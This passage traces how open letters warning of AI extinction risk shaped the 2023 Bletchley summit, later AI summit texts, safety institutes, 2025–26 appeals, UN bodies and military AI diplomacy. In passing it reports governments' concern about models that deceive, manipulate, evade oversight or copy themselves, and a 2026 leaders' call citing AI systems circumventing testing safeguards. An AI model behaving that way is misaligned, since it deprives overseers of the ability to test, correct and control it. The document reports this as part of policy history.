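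The comparison with nuclear war and pandemics differs from the grafting in the earlier letters. Comparing autonomous weapons with chemical weapons, which governments have banned, points to a ban. Comparing AI with nuclear war and pandemics shows how much attention it deserves but leaves the remedy open, since a government could think of arms treaties, disease monitoring or a larger research budget. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, favoured the nuclear comparison. He likened the moment to the years before the atomic bomb, when physicists could already foresee it, and argued that countries had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

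The comparison with nuclear weapons and pandemics is weaker as evidence, because both have killed many people, while nobody has observed AI causing anything close to extinction. The Red Cross had the same difficulty with blinding lasers, but it could show photographs of soldiers blinded by gas, whereas the signatories relied on their own expertise.

### From the letters to Bletchley Park

The letters and the official actions of 2023 correspond closely, but the evidence connecting them varies in strength. In some cases a leader cited a letter, while in others the only evidence is a meeting or suggestive timing.

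| Date in 2023 | What happened | Evidence of a link to the letters |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Twelve members of the European Parliament call for a global AI summit | They cite the pause letter |
| April | Britain sets up a £100 million AI task force | Timing alone |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | A documented meeting, before the extinction statement was public |
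| 30 May | Sunak says his government is looking at the risk | He shares the extinction statement online |
| 7 June | Britain announces the summit | The government cites the experts' warning |
| 12 June | Guterres says governments must take the warnings seriously | He paraphrases the extinction statement |
| 18 July | Britain convenes the first Security Council debate on AI | Timing alone |
| 13 September | Von der Leyen proposes an international scientific panel on AI | She quotes the extinction statement in full |
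| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute | He quotes the extinction statement in full |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park and agree a declaration | Sunak's speech six days earlier |

The clearest effect of the pause letter was in Brussels. The twelve members of the European Parliament, all working on the EU's AI Act, responded to it in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They disagreed with the letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted what they called its core message, that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". They promised rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, and asked von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a summit. Inquirer News' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023) dates the appeal to a Monday, less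 than four weeks after the letter's date.

The lawmakers in Brussels had kept the open letter's warning but dropped its call for a pause. Sunak's government did not mention their proposal for a summit when it announced its own, so there is no good evidence that it took the idea from them.

The link between the extinction statement and Britain's summit is better documented. STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* that Sunak shared the statement on the day of its release and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that he had raised AI at the recent G7 summit in Japan and would raise it with Biden the following week. The UK government's announcement on 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentioned the experts' warning near the top. It also mentioned the G7 talks,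 the meeting with the chief executives and the size of Britain's AI industry, so the statement was one of several official reasons for the summit.

The meeting of 24 May makes the order of events less clear. The UK government's official account, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks discussed as ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, who said Sunak surprised the CEOs by turning from economic opportunities to risks. They said he asked the CEOs why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war, and invited them to the summit.

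But the extinction statement was not public until six days later. Sunak may have seen it early, since the organisers had to collect signatures before releasing it, or the two people may have merged a later conversation with this one. Their memory of the invitation is equally uncertain. If it is right, Sunak was already planning the summit before the statement came out, so the statement could have helped him justify the summit but could not have given him the idea.

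Guterres used the statement to introduce a press briefing about disinformation on social media. He said the alarm about generative AI was loudest from the people who had designed it, and that they had declared it a threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". He then warned that AI must not distract governments from the damage digital platforms were already doing (Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*).

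Von der Leyen (2023) went further in her annual address to the European Parliament, quoting the statement and then proposing a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. Neither letter had asked for such a body, but the statement helped her explain why it was urgent.

In October, Sunak made the most direct argument from the statement. After quoting it, he said that losing control of AI was unlikely and that some experts thought it would never happen. But since so many of the biggest developers were warning of such dangers, he argued, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act" (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He announced an international expert report and the AI Safety Institute, which would test new models. He also said Britain would not "rush to regulate".

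On 1 November, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions neither letter. The letters are therefore connected to the declaration mainly through the host government. On the five steps of progress, frontier AI had gone from public attention to formal discussion and an adopted text in about seven months, without a negotiating mandate.

### Other reasons for the summit

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, shocked many politicians before they read any letter. The members of the European Parliament wrote that widespread public access to powerful AI had made them reconsider their work. Guterres told the Security Council in July that he had followed AI for years but was "shocked and impressed" by the newest kind (Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*).

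ChatGPT probably explains why AI became urgent in 2023 and why the letters attracted so many signatures. It does not explain why Britain chose catastrophic risk as the subject of its summit, because other governments had seen the same chatbot. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), a republished *Washington Post* report, contrasts Sunak's emphasis with the White House's. Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit, concentrated on bias, jobs and national security. The G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies on the day he signed it.

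Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told the *Post* that Sunak had focused on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7. This is unusually direct evidence from an official, even if he had reason to give a tidy explanation. It suggests that the British government wanted a subject nobody else had taken, and the extinction statement had just supplied one with famous supporters.

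Many signs suggest that Britain wanted to lead. In its June announcement, the government said the country ranked third in AI, behind the United States and China, and welcomed Palantir's new European headquarters. In a September ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), it called Britain a "world-leader" in responsible AI before turning to the summit. The *Post* report also mentions the search for influence after Brexit and an unpopular prime minister preparing for an election. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, thought Sunak deserved credit for the attempt, although he noted criticism of the summit's guest list and "doom-laden focus" (Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*). Britain's bid to lead only partly worked. According to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety*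 (2023), the Americans were unwilling to give up much of the leadership, and their commerce secretary announced a rival institute at the summit.

Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, gives the pause letter more credit. He told the *Post* that Sunak began to sound the alarm in earnest only after the letter appeared, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". The British policy paper of late March fits his account, since it left AI to existing regulators. But Tudorache had signed the April appeal and was defending a stricter European law, so he had reasons to portray the British as latecomers.

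The companies could also reach ministers without a letter, as they did at the Downing Street meeting on 24 May. The June announcement quoted Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic, praising the summit. But in TIME's account, Sunak raised the risks at the meeting himself, which counts against the idea that the executives had come to persuade him to take up the subject.

Critics also pointed to the prime minister's advisers. Matt Clifford, his representative for the summit, wrote on PoliticsHome that he hoped it would help build public expertise in AI safety faster. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment company whose backers included the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, according to The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023). Byline Times (2023) reported that Paul Christiano, a member of the British task force, had worked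 at OpenAI until 2021. Christiano had also advised Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as a major danger.

These ties show who had access, but not what anyone advised. Comparing Britain with Washington gives a rough test of the advisers' influence. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) found that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. If funded advisers decided a government's priorities, Biden's order should have focused on catastrophe at least as much as Sunak's summit did. It focused on catastrophe less, although it included measures against AI-designed biological weapons. Britain's wish for a distinctive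 subject explains that difference better, and advisers who already worried about extinction probably made the subject easier to choose.

### Warnings from the companies themselves

The landmine coalition took about three years to get landmines discussed at a review conference, while Britain announced its AI summit eleven weeks after the pause letter. A summit is easier to arrange than a treaty conference because the host government can send invitations without anyone's consent. But the people making the case to governments also differed.

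Landmine campaigners drew their authority from treating victims and clearing minefields, and they persuaded governments over the objections of the armies that used the weapons. In contrast, some of the people developing AI signed the extinction statement themselves. Sunak gave the developers' own warnings as his reason to act, which suggests that their signatures carried weight with him that outside critics might not have had.

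A letter also gave its signatories little control over the outcome. Those who signed the pause letter had no role at Bletchley comparable to that of the cluster munition campaigners, who argued over draft definitions for more than a year. The host decided who attended. After concerns that the British guest list favoured industry, the office of the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, helped get civil society leaders invited, according to the *Post*. They included Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology and the AI researcher Deb Raji.

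Critics suspected that the executives' warnings served the companies. Some researchers and civil society leaders told the *Post* that Sunak's focus was a way to court the companies, and that talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could distract politicians from laws on present harms. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, said AI was "already causing problems in the present". AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group that takes long-term risks seriously, has since argued similarly that the movements most concerned with them receive outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

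The terms the companies obtained give this charge some support. They agreed to let the British government test models early, but the promise was voluntary. TIME reports that officials then asked for the models' weights, the numerical values that make up a trained system, and the companies refused. The officials dropped the request when it became clear that a chat interface was enough for their tests. They also believed they had to stay on good terms with the companies, because the testing depended on access to the models. Tudorache told the *Post* that it made no sense to see a substantial risk and do nothing about it. By late 2025 Sunak was saying that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", according to *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025).

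Hassabis replied that governments should deal with both kinds of risk, and that it would be too late to discuss AI as capable as people just before it was built. Hendrycks also said regulators could manage present harms at the same time. Many signatories had no company to promote. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak more freely, and the experts on pandemics and nuclear technology stood to gain little. Meta's absence is also evidence against a common industry plan. The executives who signed may still have acted out of self-interest, but that would not make their warning wrong.

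The alliance did not last. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, renewed the charge that wealthy donors were behind the campaign, and one of the campaign's funders laughed off the comparison with a cult (Roytburg (2025)). By April 2026 super PACs, the American groups that raise and spend money on elections, were calling safety campaigners "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump were backing these groups. By then the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 online video projects about AI's dangers and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

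## What did later AI summits keep and drop?

Governments warned of catastrophic harm from AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and described it in more detail in Seoul six months later. They left it out of the texts they agreed in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The subject returned in the autumn of 2026, mostly outside the summit series, after AI systems had found ways around safety tests.

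### The four summit texts

The summits' names changed along with their subject. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks", such as help with chemical or biological weapons | Absent | Absent |
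| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Models that "evade human oversight" | Absent | Absent |
| Present harms | Bias, privacy, deceptive content | Privacy, accountability, environmental footprint | Information integrity, market concentration, energy use | Energy demand only |
| Jobs | Employment, as an area where AI is already in use | Retraining | Observatories to study AI's effects on work | Voluntary principles on reskilling |
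| Development | Help for poorer countries to build capacity | Fair sharing of benefits | Narrowing digital divides | The main theme |
| What governments promised | To cooperate, support research and meet again in 2024 | To seek shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit | To keep working on transparency and information integrity | Nothing beyond voluntary initiatives |

None of the four texts was binding, and none contains the word "extinction". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) comes closest. In it, 28 countries and the EU said the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". They linked part of the danger to "alignment with human intent", meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals people want it to. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where officials already had experts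 and budgets.

The promises in the Bletchley Declaration were loose. Governments resolved to work together and to act "as appropriate", and accepted that their policies might differ. The only promise with a date was to meet again in 2024, and they did. Ten of the governments and the EU joined ten companies in a separate statement on safety testing, according to *Safety Testing* (2023). China signed the declaration but did not join the testing statement.

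In Seoul, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both texts, neither of which China signed. The ministers described loss of control much more exactly than anyone had at Bletchley, citing models that might deceive or manipulate people, evade safeguards, or copy and adapt themselves without human permission. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, which Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported as "red lines", and had "the ambition" of preparing proposals before the next summit.

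The Seoul texts also began to widen the agenda. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and the ministers gave each its own section. So the summits were already moving away from a focus on catastrophic risks eight months before Donald Trump returned to office.

At the Paris summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They commended the safety work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. But the statement left out the thresholds ministers had hoped to propose, and dealt mostly with access, work, energy use and the concentration of the industry in a few firms.

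The United States and Britain, the first two countries to set up AI safety institutes, refused to sign the statement, for different reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned Europeans against heavy regulation.

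The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) drew the widest support. The copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Neither "risk" nor "safety" appears in the text. The closest passage, on security, favours "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks". The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The endorsers "take note" of six initiatives, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging them without committing to them.

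India had good reasons for its choice of subject. Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that this was the first summit of the series in the Global South and that it ended with $200 billion in investment pledges. A government whose citizens can't afford AI will naturally care more about access than about the most advanced models. But the summit attracted so many signatures partly because signing required nothing of the signatories.

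### The protest over present harms

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than a hundred organisations and individuals sent Rishi Sunak an open letter. Britain's Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns on how companies and governments use data, organised the letter. Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO signed it. The signatories called the summit a "missed opportunity" that concentrated on remote dangers while people were already losing jobs because of algorithms, which were also deciding who got loans. They objected that the workers and communities most affected were barely represented at the meeting.

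By Keck and Sikkink's account of which demands win support across borders, the protesters had the stronger case, because they could point to people AI had already harmed and to a short link between cause and injury. But they asked the host to change a subject he had announced in June, only two days before the guests arrived. The executives had raised their concerns while the summit was still being planned.

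The declaration supports the protesters' complaint about jobs, since it mentions employment only once, in a list of areas where AI is already in use. The governments did better on other present harms, naming fairness, bias, privacy and human rights and calling all of them "critically important". Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, also took up the complaint in a speech in London during the summit, asking whether a faulty algorithm that cost an elderly man his health insurance was not "existential for him".

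The usual reply is that governments can deal with both kinds of risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk management, disputes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to take catastrophe seriously, but it doesn't fully answer the unions, because two problems can both deserve attention and still compete for time at a two-day summit and for a minister's limited budget.

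*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the claim that talk of extinction distracts from real harms. One version of the claim is that such talk increases hype and investment, which then draws attention away from those harms. The paper argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may have caused the talk of extinction too. Even if the talk did raise investment, people could still address present harms. These objections are fair, but they show only that the critics' claim is unproven.

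### Testing the claim of distraction

The best evidence so far comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. The paper reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in content more than in tone.

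All participants then rated what AI could do. If the distraction claim were right, people who had read about extinction should have cared less about present harms than the control group.

| Experiment | Sample | How the extinction headlines changed ratings of present harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | AI's capability to cause them: up 0.18 on a five-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Their impact: down 0.42 on a ten-point scale; their likelihood: up 0.36 |
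| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | No clear change in capability, likelihood or impact |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the headlines distracted them from present harms.

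The fall of 0.42 in May is the one result that supports the critics. People who had just read about the end of humanity thought present harms would matter somewhat less if they happened, which is plausible because biased hiring looks small beside extinction. After the researchers corrected for chance results among the 69 hypotheses they tested across the three experiments, the fall was just short of the usual standard for significance. It also didn't recur in the larger June experiment. The effect may be real but small, or it may be due to chance.

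The main limit of Hoes and Gilardi's study is that it tested paid respondents, who rated statements straight after reading five headlines, while the unions had complained about ministers and summit agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that their result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

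A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and warned that they must not divert policymakers from more immediate dangers, although it could not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which cites the committee, finds both sides of the debate too narrow. It argues that rich countries choose which dangers count and that neither side describes the harm AI does in the Global South.

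The summit texts allow a rough test of whether governments' focus on catastrophe crowded out present harms. If it did, dropping catastrophe should have made room for them. The Paris statement fits that idea fairly well, because it left out catastrophe and covered work and the power of large firms more fully. The New Delhi text does not, because bias, privacy and human rights disappeared along with catastrophe, and access and growth took their place. Jobs received more attention after Bletchley, but mostly through training for workers, not protection against dismissal by an algorithm. Four texts are too few to settle the question, and diplomats' wording is a poor guide to what governments spend.

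### The safety institutes

The most durable results of the Bletchley summit are public bodies that test AI models. Sunak had quoted the extinction statement when he announced Britain's, and the United States announced its own at the summit. At the Seoul summit, President Yoon Suk-yeol promised a Korean institute, as Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reported, and the ten governments there agreed to link such bodies in a network.

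The institutes survived but mostly dropped the word "safety" from their names. Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers, such as AI that helps people build chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The institutes' network later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

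In this backlash, the British government kept the part of the institute's work closest to the extinction statement and dropped the part closest to the unions' letter, which critics of the extinction frame might not have expected. Officials seem to have used the word "security" as a form of grafting. Governments already accept that they must protect their citizens from weapons and hackers, so a body with that task is easier to defend against a hostile minister than one devoted to "safety", a word that opponents had come to associate with political censorship.

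The new names also narrowed the subject. The word "security" fits the danger that a terrorist will misuse a model better than the danger that nobody can control it, which was the fear behind much of the extinction statement. The amount of work the institutes still do on loss of control would be a better measure of the frame's influence than their names.

### The appeals of 2025

Campaigners answered the weaker summits with more specific demands. On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations published a Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain uses and behaviours of AI, and to enforce the bans. Suggested examples included letting AI launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without control. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) was one of the organisers.

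A month later the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist.

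Both appeals made specific demands, correcting a weakness of the 2023 extinction statement. Red lines also suit diplomats, who often draw up lists of forbidden acts, and ministers in Seoul had already promised to look for thresholds. But a specific demand is easier to refuse. No executive of a leading company who signed in 2023 could sign the superintelligence statement without opposing their own firm's plans. The deadline for an agreement on red lines is the end of December 2026, and governments have not reached one.

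### The leaders' call of September 2026

The next appeal came on 21 September 2026, when the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the European Commission. The leaders wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body.

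Støre had done something similar in 2006, when as foreign minister he announced the Oslo conference that led to the ban on cluster munitions. A few days before the AI launch, he explained his decision to act by telling the Norwegian news agency NTB that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, "we would have intervened". The story, which Digi.no carried as *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), also mentions a warning about the speed of AI development that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had posted on X the week before.

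Sunak made a similar argument in 2023, when he too treated insiders' warnings as a reason to act. By 2026 the leaders could also point to events. In their text, they mentioned "capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards" as something they had recently seen. Their call came almost exactly a year after the red lines appeal and its demands are related, but timing alone can't show that one led to the other. Støre did not credit the campaigners in his comments, nor did the leaders in the opening of their text.

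Norway also plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Norway may be the closest thing to a champion state for frontier AI.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron followed on 9 November 2026 with a meeting of about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, including Bengio's LawZero. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a copy the Dutch government published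 the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain.

The signatories traced their work to the Seoul company commitments, a G7 meeting, a Security Council debate and the leaders' call of September. They did not mention the 2025 Paris summit, which Macron himself had hosted, or the New Delhi summit. They brought back the explicit mention of loss of control, listing it with "model misalignment" and misuse in cyberattacks and weapons.

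The companies went further than any summit text had asked of them:

- They promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use".
- They promised to disclose known risks and to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, though only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- Together with the governments, they agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format.

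Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised the need for clear legal responsibility when AI does large-scale damage. Several of these points resemble lesser-known requests in the 2023 pause letter, which also asked for independent audits and legal liability. The word "pauses" also appears, as one example of what a developer's own shutdown mechanism might do. No government agreed to the six-month pause for which the letter was named.

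The signatories set no deadlines and no common risk limits, which Seoul's ministers had wanted two and a half years earlier. CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). It matters more that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part. After the meeting Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from all", which seems an overstatement.

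Britain now wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would bring in the countries missing from the Paris list but make the negotiation much harder.

### The UN panel and Guterres's deadline

The UN has a wider membership than the summits. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members summarise the evidence without prescribing policy, and the dialogue is an annual meeting open to all governments. Both cover only non-military uses of AI, which leaves autonomous weapons to the CCW.

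The Assembly set up the panel to carry out the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement that covers far more than AI, including internet access and data. The panel resembles the climate-style body that Ursula von der Leyen proposed in 2023 after quoting the extinction statement, but the statement should not be credited with it. The extinction frame may have made a scientific panel seem more urgent, but many developing countries had sought a say in how others govern AI rather than protection from AI that escapes human control. The United States later objected to the panel's appointment.

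António Guterres used both bodies to make his strongest demand so far. Closing a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

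The Barbados meeting also combined two subjects that the earlier summits had treated almost as alternatives. Participants supported an initiative to keep frontier models under human control and proposed shared regional computing power so that poorer countries could build and test AI themselves. This looks like a sensible bargain, because governments in the Global South have more reason to accept controls on frontier models if they gain something from the agreement.

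The next day Guterres told the Security Council that companies should be accountable for AI as makers of aircraft and medicines are for their products, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same speech he repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, three days after the Geneva conference declined to negotiate one.

Of the five steps of progress, frontier AI has had public attention, formal discussion and several adopted texts, but governments have never given anyone a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Guterres can ask for a mandate but can't grant one. A majority in the General Assembly could, as it did for the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but the United States would probably stay out of an AI treaty, as the nuclear-armed states did with that one. Most of the companies with the strongest models are American,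 and according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), the agreement President Trump reached with their executives in September relies mainly on self-regulation.

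## Which AI risks reached diplomats without a public campaign, and which were left out?

Two military uses of AI reached the diplomatic agenda without a public campaign. Governments themselves proposed talks on how armies should use AI in general, and on keeping it out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Software that suggests targets for an officer to approve took longer to be discussed, although armies were already using it in war.

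### Responsible military AI

In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on "responsible AI in the military domain" (REAIM), which covered military AI as a whole rather than one kind of weapon. The hosts invited other governments themselves, so no state could veto the agenda.

The hosts presented AI as both useful and dangerous. In *UNGA 1C80*, a statement by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, Dutch diplomats told the UN that AI "can protect civilians and prevent wars" in the right hands and do the opposite in the wrong ones. A defence ministry can accept that description more easily than a demand for a ban, because it treats the technology as legitimate and only requires armies to use it well.

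| Summit | Text | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The first two totals come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school. The third comes from the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Only 35 of the 85 governments at A Coruña signed on the day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. Signing required little of them. The declaration's 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage governments to share information about oversight "where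 consistent with national security". Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries reluctant to sign joint agreements.

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. It calls for armies to obey international law, test their systems and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty governments endorsed it. American diplomats were resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons in the CCW at the time. A voluntary declaration probably appealed to them because it let them write the standards themselves.

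In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly, which includes many states that had not endorsed the summit texts. According to a United Nations summary, their draft resolution mentioned the risks of an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. ICRAC, the roboticists' committee, had originally raised similar concerns, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots played them down.

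The Assembly adopted a second resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to United Nations records, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The United States, which had voted for the 2024 version, now objected that the text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

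The resolution produced the first UN meeting on military AI, a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States stayed away and Russia opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful but agreed on little else. Of the five steps of progress, military AI has therefore had formal discussion and several adopted texts but no negotiating mandate, mostly with little public attention.

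The summits are weaker evidence against the influence of campaigns than they look. Campaigners did not propose the summits, but they had already got autonomous weapons discussed in the CCW, which probably helped lead foreign ministries to assign staff to military AI.

### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command and control is the network of sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a launch. AI could help them sort warnings faster, but many experts fear that false or corrupted data could lead it to recommend a hasty launch. Leaders could also have less time to think, a risk that speakers discussed at a forum on banning nuclear weapons (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

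The nuclear-armed states themselves raised the issue of human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said publicly that they would keep human control over decisions about their use. The first version of the American political declaration asked other governments to promise the same, but the version those governments endorsed in November 2023 left out the promise. The text of the 2024 Seoul summit included it again, and according to Just Security, a law and policy site, that wording was the main reason China refused to endorse the text.

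Two months later, in Lima, President Xi Jinping accepted the principle when he and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have objected less to the rule than to letting sixty other governments help write it. A statement with Biden also treated China as an equal of the United States. Academics and former officials from both countries had been discussing military AI in unofficial meetings for years, and those meetings may have done more to prepare the statement than any public campaign.

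Mexico then took the matter to the General Assembly. Its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said people must always make the decisions involving weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). The resolution the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 "demands" human control over nuclear command systems until states eliminate the weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). No nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

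Several nuclear powers had already promised not to let machines launch missiles, so their votes do not show that they want this. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them. Mexico had combined a demand that nuclear powers could accept with one they have always refused. That made sense for a country committed to abolition, but it gave the nuclear powers an easy reason not to support the text.

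The United States and China have kept talking outside the UN. Axios reported that in September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement. If Bessent was right, the promise goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but a spoken account from one side does little to bind either government.

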